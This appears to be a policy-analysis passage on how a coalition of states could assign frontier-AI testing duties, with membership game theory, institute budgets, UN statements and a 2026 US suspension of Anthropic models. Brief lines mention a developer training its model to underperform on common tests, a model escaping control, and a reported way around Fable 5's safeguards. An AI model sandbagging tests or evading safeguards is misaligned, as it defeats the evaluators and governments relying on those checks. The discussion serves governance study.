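The rule gives these results for four imaginary members. All four also have the duties of a deployer state.

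| State | Largest model (operations) | Test score | Largest customer's chips on its territory (H100 equivalents) | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aldora | 4.1 × 10²⁵, planned | None yet | 0 | Home |
| Brevia | 3 × 10²⁴ | 138 | 20,000 | Host |
| Castria | 6 × 10²⁴ | 152 | 4,000 | Home |
| Dorvania | None | None | 1,500, with 40,000 planned | Deployer, then host |

Aldora is poor and has no large data centre. On 1 March its only AI company reserves 20,000 chips in Brevia for 60 days, starting on 1 May. At the same assumed speed, the size of the run is:

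- 20,000 chips × 10¹⁵ operations a second × 40% × 5.18 million seconds ≈ 4.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

Aldora's home-state duties begin on 1 March, which gives the coalition two months to send evaluators and money. If the duties began only when the training run passed 10²⁵ operations, they would start on 15 May. If they began at release, the company's staff might already have used the model for months.

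Brevia, a rich state that resembles the Emirates, has host-state duties because of the Aldoran company's contract. Its national laboratory has to run the common tests on its own model, which is too small and too weak to make Brevia a home state. If the laboratory reserved enough chips for a run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations, Brevia would have home-state duties as well from that day.

Castria's developer is as efficient as the makers of Kimi K2.5. A rule based only on a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would leave Castria in the lighter group, but the model's score of 152 makes Castria a home state before anyone at the company can use the model. The rule is also easiest to cheat here, because the developer could train its model to do badly on the common tests. Evaluators from other members would therefore need to repeat some of those tests without warning.

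Dorvania approves a data centre on 1 March that will hold 40,000 chips for a single foreign customer. The builders finish on 1 July, matching the fastest time that Finke cites. Because Dorvania becomes a host state on the day of approval, it has four months to write its rules for the site before it opens. If the coalition classified states only every January, Dorvania would remain a deployer state for the first six months of operation. In that time, the customer could complete about 25 runs of 10²⁵ operations, each taking about a week.

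In September, Aldora's AI company moves its registered office to Dorvania, attracted by the new data centre. Aldora keeps its duties until Dorvania takes them over. If most of the engineers stay in Aldora, both countries are home states, and they have to agree which of them will admit the testers.

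## Would lighter terms bring in more members or let risky work escape testing?

The Aldoran company moved for a better data centre, but companies might also move for lighter testing terms. Economists call it leakage when a regulated activity shifts to a place with fewer rules. Lighter terms for deployer states would probably attract members with little loss of safety, as long as the terms end when a member starts to host or train frontier models. It would be harder to stop that member from leaving the coalition when the lighter terms end.

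### Wide membership and demanding rules

States join treaties voluntarily, and there is no world government to punish those that stay out. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, as Barrett explains in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999). Each member must be better off inside the treaty than outside it, and the others must be willing to carry out any punishment they threaten.

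Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, shows how this limits membership. In his simplest model, identical countries decide whether to make an effort that costs them something and benefits everyone. Suppose there are ten countries, the effort costs 10, and each country that makes it gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 3:

- With three members, each gets 3 × 3 − 10 = −1, so the treaty isn't worth having.
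- With four members, each gets 4 × 3 − 10 = 2. If one left, the other three would give up, so it stays.
- With five members, each gets 5 × 3 − 10 = 5. A member that left would pay nothing and still get 4 × 3 = 12, so it leaves.

The treaty stops at four members, although each country would gain 20 if all ten took part. If the benefit were 1.05, the effort would be worthwhile only with all ten, and any country that left would end the treaty. All ten would therefore join, but each would gain 0.5. Barrett concludes that the world's 200 or so countries can sustain full cooperation only when the total gains are small.

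Diplomats can get more signatures by asking for less. *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms* quotes the example of a plan for the Mediterranean that won consensus by dropping any meaningful restrictions. But a weak treaty with many members can do more good than a strict one with few. Barrett favours wide membership where the total cost falls as more countries take part, as it does for cutting emissions. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* finds that loose agreements can leave every country better off even though they don't last as long. Weak terms suit testing less well, because home states could leave out whole categories of danger.

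In a 2004 model by the political scientist Michael Gilligan, the trade-off arises only when all members must adopt the same policy. If policies can differ, a reluctant state can join without weakening what the others do. This supports lighter terms for Kenya, because they would not reduce the testing of American models, but not for a second home state, whose own models would then be less well tested.

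A coalition could also admit members in stages. Many international organisations start small and expand, and Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) argue in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* that founders have a rational reason to do this. A few committed states can agree on a high standard and then admit others as they become willing to meet it. If everyone joined at the start, the reluctant states would help set the standard and would probably lower it.

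In AI, however, the most committed states often have no frontier developers. If signatories of the Call for Control such as Finland and Kenya founded the coalition, they could not order a test of an unreleased model until the United States or China joined. If states with frontier developers founded it, testing could start at once, but the standards might be weak.

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, suggests addressing climate change through separate but linked agreements, each covering part of the problem. For AI, states with frontier developers could sign one agreement on testing, and a wider group could sign another on incident reports and government purchasing, without either group having to wait for the other.

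### Penalties for staying out

A penalty on outsiders can make a demanding agreement worth joining. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, modelled a group of countries that set a minimum carbon price and put a tariff on all imports from non-members. He divided the world into 15 regions and calculated which would join at four carbon prices, with tariffs from zero to 10 per cent.

Without a tariff, no region joined. In one example with a carbon price of $25 a tonne and the other high-income countries already members, joining would leave the United States $8.2 billion a year worse off than staying out. With a 4 per cent tariff, joining would leave it $44.1 billion better off.

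When the target carbon price was $100 a tonne, even a 10 per cent tariff did not bring in every region. With medium tariffs, the $100 target produced a lower average carbon price than a $50 target, because most regions preferred paying the tariff to joining. An AI coalition that made every member build a full testing institute could likewise demand so much that few states joined.

The tariffs in Nordhaus's model benefit the countries that charge them, which makes the threat easier to believe. The model also assumes that outsiders don't retaliate, but the United States probably would. But if a coalition refuses to sell chips to an outsider, its own suppliers lose a customer. Barrett warns that large punishments often lack credibility because they also hurt the countries that impose them.

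Fear of leakage can make a threat of trade restrictions more credible. Barrett thinks the Montreal Protocol's trade measures were credible mainly because members worried that production would move to non-members. AI companies that had to pay for tests might likewise support a ban on untested foreign models. But the MIRI Technical Governance Team, the research group behind the draft by Scher and Abecassis, says these companies might lobby their governments not to join if rivals outside the agreement could undercut them.

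Barrett also argues that a penalty strong enough to keep members from leaving will deter cheating, since the worst a cheating member can do is behave like a non-member. This is less reassuring for AI testing, because a company can skip a test in secret, while a state cannot leave a coalition unnoticed.

### One untested developer

In a weakest-link problem, the result depends on whoever does least. Frontier testing resembles one among states that train models. Suppose three states each have one developer. In any year, each developer has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster if nobody tests its models and a 1 per cent chance if somebody does. If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is:

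| Developers whose models are tested | Calculation | Chance of a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 − 0.90³ | 27% |
| One | 1 − 0.99 × 0.90² | 20% |
| Two | 1 − 0.99² × 0.90 | 12% |
| All three | 1 − 0.99³ | 3% |

With these invented figures, one untested developer makes a disaster four times as likely as if all three were tested. But the tests in the other two states are still worthwhile because they reduce the chance from 27 to 12 per cent. A coalition can therefore start without every home state, as long as it keeps trying to bring in the rest.

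The last home state outside the coalition may have little reason to join. The New Republic's *Disease Eradication and the Role of International Organizations* quotes Barrett on the same problem in public health, where the last country to eliminate a disease ends it for the world but considers only its own benefit. The last home state would pay for its tests but share the added safety with everyone else, and its companies might lose a head start. Other members may have to offer it something in return for joining.

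Deployer states can add to safety without running such tests, because they are customers. The more of them refuse untested models, the more a developer loses by skipping the tests. Barrett notes that once a treaty includes trade penalties, each country prefers to join if enough others have joined. Lighter terms could help a coalition reach that point, because each new member closes another market to untested models.

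Even a single country can sometimes get a company to change its product. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding an age check and a form for people who didn't want it to train models on their data. But Italy is a large market and part of the EU. A company might find it easier to leave a small country than to change its product.

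Bans are also hard to enforce on individual users. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. A deployer state would have more control over what its ministries and hospitals buy than over what people use on their phones.

Deployer states can also report incidents that developers miss or are slow to disclose, as the Medicare breach showed. Each state that joins also leaves developers with one fewer place to go for lighter rules, though few deployer states could host a frontier training run today. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a world divided into a "Compute North" with chips for training, a "Compute South" with chips for running models and a "Compute Desert" with neither. Developers couldn't yet move training to a country in the Compute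 Desert, but admitting it now means it accepts the rules before anyone offers it a data centre.

### What a testing institute costs

The table gives approximate annual budgets, in US dollars, for four national institutes. Singapore's figure is for the university centre that houses its institute, and assumes the centre spends its funding evenly over five years.

| Institute | Public funding | US$ million a year |
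|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year (2025) | Nearly 90 |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, under its earlier name | Up to $10 million for 2024 | 10 |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years from 2024 | 7 |
| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre | S$50 million, announced in 2022 | 8 |

These budgets don't cover the same work. The AI Security Institute also advises the government and has more than £15 million for research grants, so its budget overstates the cost of testing alone. Other institutes may use computers or staff that another public body pays for, so their budgets may understate that cost.

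A state could probably take part in joint exercises and test released models on a budget like Canada's. The British figure is a better guide to the cost of repeating the most dangerous tests on unreleased models.

### An offer to a deployer state

Elmora is an invented deployer state deciding whether to join a coalition. Membership is worth $20 million a year to Elmora. Full testing would cost it $50 million a year, and light duties would cost $2 million a year. A foreign developer may later offer it a training cluster worth $100 million a year. For simplicity, staying outside without the cluster is worth nothing.

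| Elmora's position | Membership | Duties | Cluster | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joins on uniform terms | 20 | −50 | 0 | −30 |
| Joins on light terms | 20 | −2 | 0 | 18 |
| Hosts the cluster, with permanent light terms | 20 | −2 | 100 | 118 |
| Hosts the cluster, which triggers full duties | 20 | −50 | 100 | 70 |
| Leaves and keeps the cluster | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Leaves and loses the chips | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

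Elmora stays out under uniform terms and joins under light ones. If the light terms are permanent, it accepts the cluster, gains 118 and has no duty to get the developer's models tested. The coalition gains a member, but the developer can avoid testing by working in Elmora.

A trigger that imposes full duties when Elmora hosts the cluster closes that gap in the rules. But Elmora would then gain 70 by staying in the coalition and 100 by leaving, so it leaves. If it would lose the chips by leaving, it stays and has the models tested.

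Uniform terms would not have prevented this. Elmora would have stayed out of the coalition from the start and could have accepted the cluster without having promised anything. The coalition therefore needs some control over the chips whichever terms it chooses.

That hold can keep Elmora in the coalition without making the cluster worthless. Full testing takes away 30 more than membership adds, so Elmora will stay if it would lose more than 30 by leaving. For example, if losing repairs and replacement parts cut the cluster's value outside the coalition from 100 to 65, Elmora would prefer the 70 it gets inside.

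The timing of the loss also matters, because Elmora's existing chips would keep working after it left. Suppose that leaving only stops new deliveries, and that the old chips keep their full value for three years before becoming worthless. Over five years, Elmora would gain 300 by leaving (3 × 100) and 350 by staying (5 × 70), so it would stay. If the chips lasted four years, it would gain 400 by leaving, so it would leave. A government that badly needed money this year might leave in either case.

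A coalition could have suppliers lease the chips instead of selling them, and end the lease if a state leaves. Under the MIRI Technical Governance Team's stricter draft, a departing state would have twelve months to help put its large chip clusters out of use, and other states could take action against it later if it raced to build superintelligence. Belfield suggests that the newest chips could go first to the joint project run by the United States and its allies, which would later pass them on to licensed organisations in participating states. A state that left would miss each new generation of chips. But Belfield's plan could also reduce the number of leading AI projects from perhaps four to one, which is a lot to give up to keep Elmora in the coalition.

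All of these arrangements depend on the suppliers. The MIRI Technical Governance Team points out that besides Taiwan's factories and ASML's machines, AI chips need a special kind of memory that comes mainly from three Korean and American companies. A coalition that included all these suppliers could seriously threaten to withhold chips. That threat would be much weaker if China stayed out and could offer Elmora good enough chips.

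The cost of 50 assumes that Elmora has to test the developer's models itself. If the developer's home state runs the tests, Elmora might only have to inspect the site and refuse to host untested models, at a cost of 15. It would then gain 105 inside the coalition and 100 outside, so it would stay even if it could keep the chips. The same is true for any cost below 20, the value of membership. At a cost of 15, Elmora would also gain 5 by joining on uniform terms, so the case for lighter terms weakens if members can share testing at low cost.

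The example counts only money, but governments also care about security. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which considers a race between two major states, argues that an agreement is more stable if it greatly reduces the chance of catastrophe, because a state that leaves has more to lose. Elmora might therefore stay for less than the example suggests if its government believed the tests worked. But the paper also notes that an agreement is less stable if the first state to break it gains a large advantage, which is a greater danger with home states than with Elmora.

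### Do AI companies move to avoid rules?

There is little public evidence that AI companies move to avoid safety rules, and most of it consists of predictions. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects several of them. OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage" will push AI development towards places with little oversight, and it told a British consultation on copyright that companies make strategic choices about where to train their models. Other industry witnesses have predicted that founders will leave for the United States or Dubai. These companies have an interest in lighter rules, and they can issue such warnings without having to act on them.

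In May 2023, Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, then said within days that it had no plans to leave. Companies have more often held back a product. Meta, for example, announced in 2024 that it would not release a new model in the EU because it found the rules unpredictable. Holding back a product gives Europeans less choice but does not move research or training elsewhere.

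There is better evidence that companies move training abroad to get chips. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had carried hard drives full of data to Malaysia to train a model on Nvidia chips. The Financial Times later reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asia to use such chips, which American export controls had made hard to get in China. Companies can evidently move training across a border when they have a strong enough reason, although these companies were looking for hardware and kept their headquarters in China.

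Leakage is probably more likely in industries where companies can move easily. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026) examines initial coin offerings, in which companies raise money by selling new digital tokens. In July 2017 the American securities regulator warned that some of these tokens fell under its rules. This gave sellers a reason to move to Europe, and moving was potentially cheap because they could reach buyers anywhere over the internet. Moving is much harder for a frontier developer, which needs thousands of chips, a great deal of electricity and scarce staff.

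A developer that moved only its training abroad would also remain under its home state's authority, but researchers can leave one by one. The MIRI Technical Governance Team worries that even a few could greatly help a project abroad, because so few people can advance frontier AI. Its draft would have members forbid their citizens to help with banned research anywhere. Such a rule would be excessive for a testing condition, because testing allows the research to continue. It could also stop a Kenyan institute from hiring the experts it needs.

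Few governments have yet required testing that a company might want to avoid, so the lack of documented moves is not strong evidence that companies would stay put. A coalition could learn more by requiring developers to report plans to move a large training run or their headquarters, and by asking them why.

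## What would each side want in return for unequal terms?

Elmora compared costs when it decided whether to join a coalition, but real governments also consider whether the terms are fair. States without frontier developers want access to models, help with testing and a say in the rules. States with developers would want to protect their companies' lead and secrets, and to stop other members from voting for tests that apply only to American or Chinese firms.

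The two sides could trade these things, but a home state can withdraw some more easily than others. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic cut off foreign users in a single evening, so a promise of access to models may not be worth much. Test results, trained staff and votes are harder to withdraw.

### Four grounds for unequal duties

Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, chaired the UN General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026. As it closed, he said many speakers had asked who designs AI, who benefits, who bears the risks and who is accountable for harm. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* reports that 128 delegations addressed AI, up from five in 2022.

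A state might owe more because its companies cause the risk, because it has the means to reduce that risk, or because it profits from frontier AI. A state might be owed something if foreign models could harm its people and it has no control over the developers. The table applies these grounds to three states.

| Ground | United States | Norway | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its companies cause the risk | Yes | No | No |
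| It has the means to reduce the risk | Yes | Money, but no authority over developers | Little |
| It profits from frontier AI | Through its companies and their taxes | Through shares that its state fund owns | Little |
| It is exposed without control | No, it can give developers orders | Yes | Yes, with weaker defences |

The grounds for unequal terms conflict when a rich state uses frontier AI but has no frontier developer. Norway, for example, has no developer to test and could not order a test of an American model, even though an untested one could disrupt its hospitals. It could therefore ask for light duties and early warnings. But Norway can afford to pay for testing, and its state investment fund owns shares in Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia, so a poorer member could fairly ask why it wasn't paying more.

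Exposure also varies among states that have no control. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, notes that many developing countries have weak cyber defences, hospitals with little spare capacity, and economies that depend on a few digital platforms. The same cyberattack could do more lasting damage in Kenya than in Norway.

A coalition could reduce these conflicts by basing each term on a different reason for treating states unequally. States whose companies cause the risk would have to ensure the models are tested, states with money or profits would pay, and states exposed to the risk would get prompt warnings and a vote. Norway would then pay and vote without testing unreleased American models. Aldora, the invented poor country with a frontier developer, would have to ensure its developer's models are tested, and richer members would cover the cost.

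Members would still have to agree how much each should pay. They could raise the money through a levy on developers' revenue from frontier models. If that revenue came to $100 billion a year, a levy of 0.1 per cent would raise $100 million, slightly more than the annual budget of the UK AI Security Institute. Developers would probably pass some of the cost on to customers, including those in Kenya.

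### What governments said at the UN

Several governments asked for a part in writing the rules. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) quotes Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, who wanted AI governed by rules that "every State has had the opportunity to shape". South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, called for Africa to have a stake in the rules on AI development and deployment. The Democratic Republic of the Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries should not merely receive standards they had little part in shaping.

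In the statements that Jahangir and Hendrix collected, no one asks for lighter testing duties. If a coalition offered Barbados an exemption from testing but no vote, it would be offering something Barbados had not requested.

Pakistan was more worried about access. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but told the Security Council that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping" by a few countries or companies. In November, Pakistan's UN ambassador, Syed Haider Shah, warned against security measures that block other countries' access to technology and infrastructure, according to the Turkish news report *Pakistan BM Daimi Temsilcisi Shah, nükleer komutada yapay zeka kullanımına karşı çıktı*. He also defended every state's right to use technology peacefully, much as Article IV of the NPT does for nuclear energy. According to Anews' *Nuclear weapons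 must remain under human control* (2026), he wanted all UN members to take part in developing technologies that matter to everyone.

A testing condition can become gatekeeping if only a few states decide which models pass. Dar's warning would apply if, for example, American testers delayed a cheap Pakistani model while quickly clearing American competitors. A coalition could reduce that danger by publishing its tests, setting a deadline for results and letting developers appeal to evaluators from another country.

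India's external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models. India would probably reject any arrangement that permanently kept it a deployer state, as a literal copy of the NPT would. It might accept home-state duties that began when an Indian company planned a large training run, if the same duties applied to American companies.

Nigeria and Argentina objected to precaution itself. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, said his country would not "surrender our technological future to paranoia" and stressed AI's uses in health care, education and farming. But Nigeria is drafting strict duties for AI providers, so the speech may reflect its view of foreign restrictions more than its plans at home.

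Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised not to regulate pre-emptively and offered limited liability to companies that operate with AI agents, as well as tax incentives. Requiring tests before release would be pre-emptive regulation. Argentina might still accept the lightest duty of a deployer state, a rule that ministries buy only tested models, because it restricts the government rather than companies. It would be much less likely to accept the duties of a host state. If it stayed outside the coalition and attracted large data centres, it could become the kind of refuge that worries supporters of uniform terms.

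The United States disputed the risk that would justify its heavier duties. President Trump told the UN that people had vastly exaggerated the dangers of AI, as he believes they have with climate change. An argument based on the risks American companies create is therefore unlikely to persuade his administration, although it had treated one company's models as a security threat three months before the speech.

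Some African governments can offer minerals in return for a larger role. Lamola tied Africa's claim to such a role to the continent's critical minerals, and Congo's prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, linked AI infrastructure to minerals such as cobalt. Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, and Pax Silica exists partly to secure minerals. But most cobalt goes into batteries, so withholding it would hurt carmakers more than AI developers.

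### Ryan's case against a coalition of democracies

Jordan Ryan, a former UN official, supports Amodei's call for governments to test frontier models and block dangerous ones. He objects to the international half of the plan, a coalition of democracies. An engineered virus or a model that escaped control would harm people in every country, whether or not their governments belonged to the coalition.

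Ryan argues that a closed group would struggle with verification and legitimacy. Inspectors need access to the places where the risk arises, including countries the members distrust, and governments are more likely to follow rules they helped write. He points out that Amodei's essay mentions the developing world once, as a recipient of benefits the coalition might hand out.

He proposes four steps:

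- a UN General Assembly process on verifying frontier AI, before the next big advance in capability;
- a central role in setting testing and reporting standards for the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks;
- verification methods that can work between rivals, based on experience with arms control;
- authority to certify the most dangerous systems, and restrict them if necessary, for a body with wider legitimacy than any one coalition.

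Defenders of a small coalition could reply that it can start sooner. A coalition that included the United States could order tests of most of the world's frontier models while diplomats were still planning a UN conference. A broad negotiation can take years and still fail because one powerful state rejects the result. Ryan himself recalls that in 2001 the United States abandoned a decade of work on verifying the Biological Weapons Convention.

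The reply is strong for American models, because testing them would protect people in Barbados even if Barbados had no vote. It is weaker for Chinese models, which a coalition of democracies could not inspect. Early rules can also be hard to change once companies have built their testing around them, so the founders' advantage could last long after other states joined.

Ryan calls coordination among democracies "only the beginning", so he might not object to a small group starting first. The founders could begin testing at once and agree that their standards would lapse after two years unless the enlarged membership approved them. In the meantime, states could discuss wider rules at the UN's second Global Dialogue on AI Governance in New York in May 2027 and at the AI summit Switzerland is hosting in Geneva that June.

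### Anthropic's models in June 2026

A dispute over two of Anthropic's models showed how little control even close American allies have. Fable 5 was available to the public, while Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed and went to selected users. The main events were:

- 12 June: at 5.21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic receives an order to suspend both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees and others living in the United States. It disables them for every customer.
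- 15–17 June: leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, meet at Evian in France.
- 26 June: the government eases some restrictions on Mythos 5, letting Anthropic provide it to organisations that officials have approved.
- 30 June: the Commerce Department lifts the controls, and Anthropic says it will begin restoring access the next day.

The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Americans lost access as well as foreigners, although the order did not require cutting off Americans.

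The US government was concerned that users could get round Fable's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that CNN had learned that Amazon found a way to do this. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that the method was narrow and exposed only minor flaws that other public models could find. The company said that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases.

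Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic settled the matter by agreeing to work with the government on protocols for future models. This gave American officials influence over later releases, while allied governments had no comparable agreement.

The allies had a defensive tool at stake as well as a chatbot. Before the order, Anthropic had let organisations in more than 15 countries use Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own systems, including in health care, power and water. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* puts the number at about 150 organisations and, citing the Financial Times, names France, Germany, Japan, India and Australia among the countries. Those organisations lost the tool because of a fault that, on Anthropic's account, had not led to any known harm.

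A state that does more of the testing cannot assume that it will get reliable access in return. The UK AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch, but British users lost both models along with everyone else.

At Evian, several delegations discussed giving "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, access to advanced American models. They raised the idea mainly with the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, around the opening dinner, according to a Reuters report based on diplomatic sources and carried by the Jerusalem Post (*G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*). Clubic reports that the summit ended without agreement on the idea.

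France's president, Emmanuel Macron, tried to persuade Washington that reliable access was in its own interest. He said nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could stop working at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, wanted democracies to have unrestricted access to advanced models so that they could protect critical infrastructure. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said on his way to the G7 summit that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI", according to ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026).

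The leaders' joint statement asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier AI could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. At a closed lunch on the last day, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI, but Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, reports no binding outcome. Kenya and India were among the guests invited to some of the summit's discussions, but a trusted-partner scheme might not have included them.

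### The home states' objections

American governments worry that testing could make their companies lose their lead. Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci* reports that Vice President J. D. Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that rules should support AI's development. He said AI would not bring about an industrial revolution if governments stopped its creators from taking risks. The United States and the UK refused to sign the summit's declaration, although 61 countries signed it, including China and India.

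How far testing would set developers back depends on how long it takes and whether rivals have to do the same. If Chinese developers skipped it, a one-month test before each release could use up about a seventh of the seven-month American lead that Finke estimates. The loss would be smaller if testers worked while the company was still training the model. Companies might also prefer a known test to the way the government acted in June. Anthropic objected to that action but still supported a power to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process.

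Testing could also expose secrets. An evaluator with a model's weights could leak them, and a detailed report on how to defeat the model's safeguards would help attackers. To limit the risk, foreign evaluators could work on the developer's premises and take away only their findings. Deployer states would need similar protection, because a test on a Kenyan hospital's systems could show an American company how to break into them.

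A home state's third objection is that members without frontier developers could vote for expensive tests and leave its companies to pay. Those members might gain commercially if a delay gave their own smaller companies time to catch up. The members could reply that American developers impose risks on countries that never agreed to them. Both complaints are reasonable, and the voting rules would have to address them.

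### What they could exchange

Dennis and colleagues divide benefit sharing into three types: sharing the resources used to develop AI, access to finished systems, or part of the money AI earns. They warn that sharing may be redundant if the market would spread the benefits anyway. Kenya would gain little from a promise of models its citizens can already buy, but it could gain a lot from early use of a restricted model to find weaknesses in its payment systems.

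Access can also create dependence. Dennis and colleagues note that a country that has built its plans around benefits from a home state may end up more vulnerable than before if that state withdraws them. A strict condition, such as using only one company's cloud services, could also stop the country from building its own industry. They add that many technology transfers under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism came with restrictive intellectual property terms, which made it hard for recipients to adapt the technology.

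A coalition could therefore limit how a home state suspends access. For example, the state would have to give other members written reasons within two days and let their qualified testers examine the fault. After 14 days, it would have to restore access or ask a panel of members for more time. Under this rule, the June suspension would have needed the panel's approval for its last few days. The United States might refuse to let foreigners review a security decision, but it would at least have to tell its allies why they had lost the model.

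Computing power is harder to take back once the chips are in Kenya. It is also riskier to share, because people can use the same chips to train a dangerous model. Dennis and colleagues cite research suggesting that sharing technology could encourage a country to join an AI race by improving its chances of winning. Sharing could also discourage racing, since a country that expects a share of the benefits has less reason to race. A coalition could instead offer time on computers in another member's data centre, which is enough for many tests and lets the host state see how much computing the visitors use.

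Test results are easy to copy, and nobody can revoke a report that a government has already read. A home state could give every member a summary of which tests a model passed and which version the testers used. Details that could help an attacker would go only to governments able to protect them. This might exclude the poorest members from the most useful findings, so the home state should also warn any member directly if a test uncovers a flaw in that member's systems.

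Funding for evaluators would bring longer-lasting benefits than model access, because trained people keep their skills if the funding ends. Suminwa supported a proposed capacity-building fund at the UN, and the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund is a precedent. Britain's foreign secretary told the Security Council that the country's testing institute already shares its expertise (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A Kenyan evaluator could spend a year at the institute and return to test models in Kiswahili, which would also help developers. Some evaluators would probably leave for better-paid jobs at AI companies, so the coalition would have to keep training new ones.

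In return, home states could ask members to accept one set of test results, as governments already do for security products. The British government similarly wants a single set of global standards. The exchange would fail if members came to distrust the results, so home states have a reason to admit outside evaluators.

### How lighter duties could cost a state its vote

Home states could argue that members should have votes in proportion to their testing duties. Kenya would then accept less influence in return for lighter terms. Some organisations already favour members with more technical capacity. The IAEA, for example, reserves seats on its board for the states most advanced in nuclear technology.

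A state can also lose influence without any formal rule. Officials who have never run a test find it hard to challenge a draft written by experienced testers. In the testing institutes' joint exercise on AI agents, Kenya had some say over what counted as fraud because it wrote ten of the tasks. A deployer state that did no testing would have had less to contribute.

To see how three voting rules change the result, suppose a coalition has two home states, four host states and 18 deployer states. The first rule gives each state one vote. The second allocates votes by computing power, so each home state has 45 per cent of the votes, each host state has 2 per cent, and the deployer states share 2 per cent. Both rules require two-thirds of the votes. The third rule requires two-thirds of the states, including a majority of the home states and a majority of the other states.

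| Proposal and supporters | One state, one vote | Votes by computing power | Majority in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add three months of tests: all deployer states and two hosts | Passes (20 of 24) | Fails (6%) | Fails |
| Drop a test for biological weapons: both home states and one host | Fails (3 of 24) | Passes (92%) | Fails |
| Report incidents within five days: everyone except one home state | Passes (23 of 24) | Fails (55%) | Fails |

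The first rule confirms the home states' fear, and the second lets them weaken the tests on their own. The third prevents either group from imposing its wishes on the other. The Montreal Protocol has a similar rule for tightening its limits when consensus fails. Two-thirds of the parties voting must agree, including a majority of the Article 5 parties and a majority of the others. But with only two home states, a majority means both of them, so either could block a popular rule on reporting incidents.

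The coalition could limit the double majority to changes in the tests. Rules that apply to every member, such as a deadline for reporting incidents, could pass with a two-thirds vote of the states. After a serious incident, a panel of experts could add a test for six months without a vote, and the members would then decide whether to keep it. Since the double majority makes the original tests hard to change, deployer states would have to press for the tests they care about before they join.

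Norway adopts most of the rules of the EU's single market in return for access to it. Norwegian experts can comment on drafts, but Norway has no vote when the EU passes the rules. Norway judges access to the market to be worth accepting these terms. A coalition whose main benefit was access to models would be offering less if a developer's home state could withdraw that access as quickly as the United States did in June.

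A deployer state also has to consider that it might later become a home state. If Kenya gave up its vote in return for lighter duties and a Kenyan company then planned a frontier model, the full tests would apply to that company. Kenya would have had no say in those tests, and the company's foreign competitors might have helped their own governments write them.
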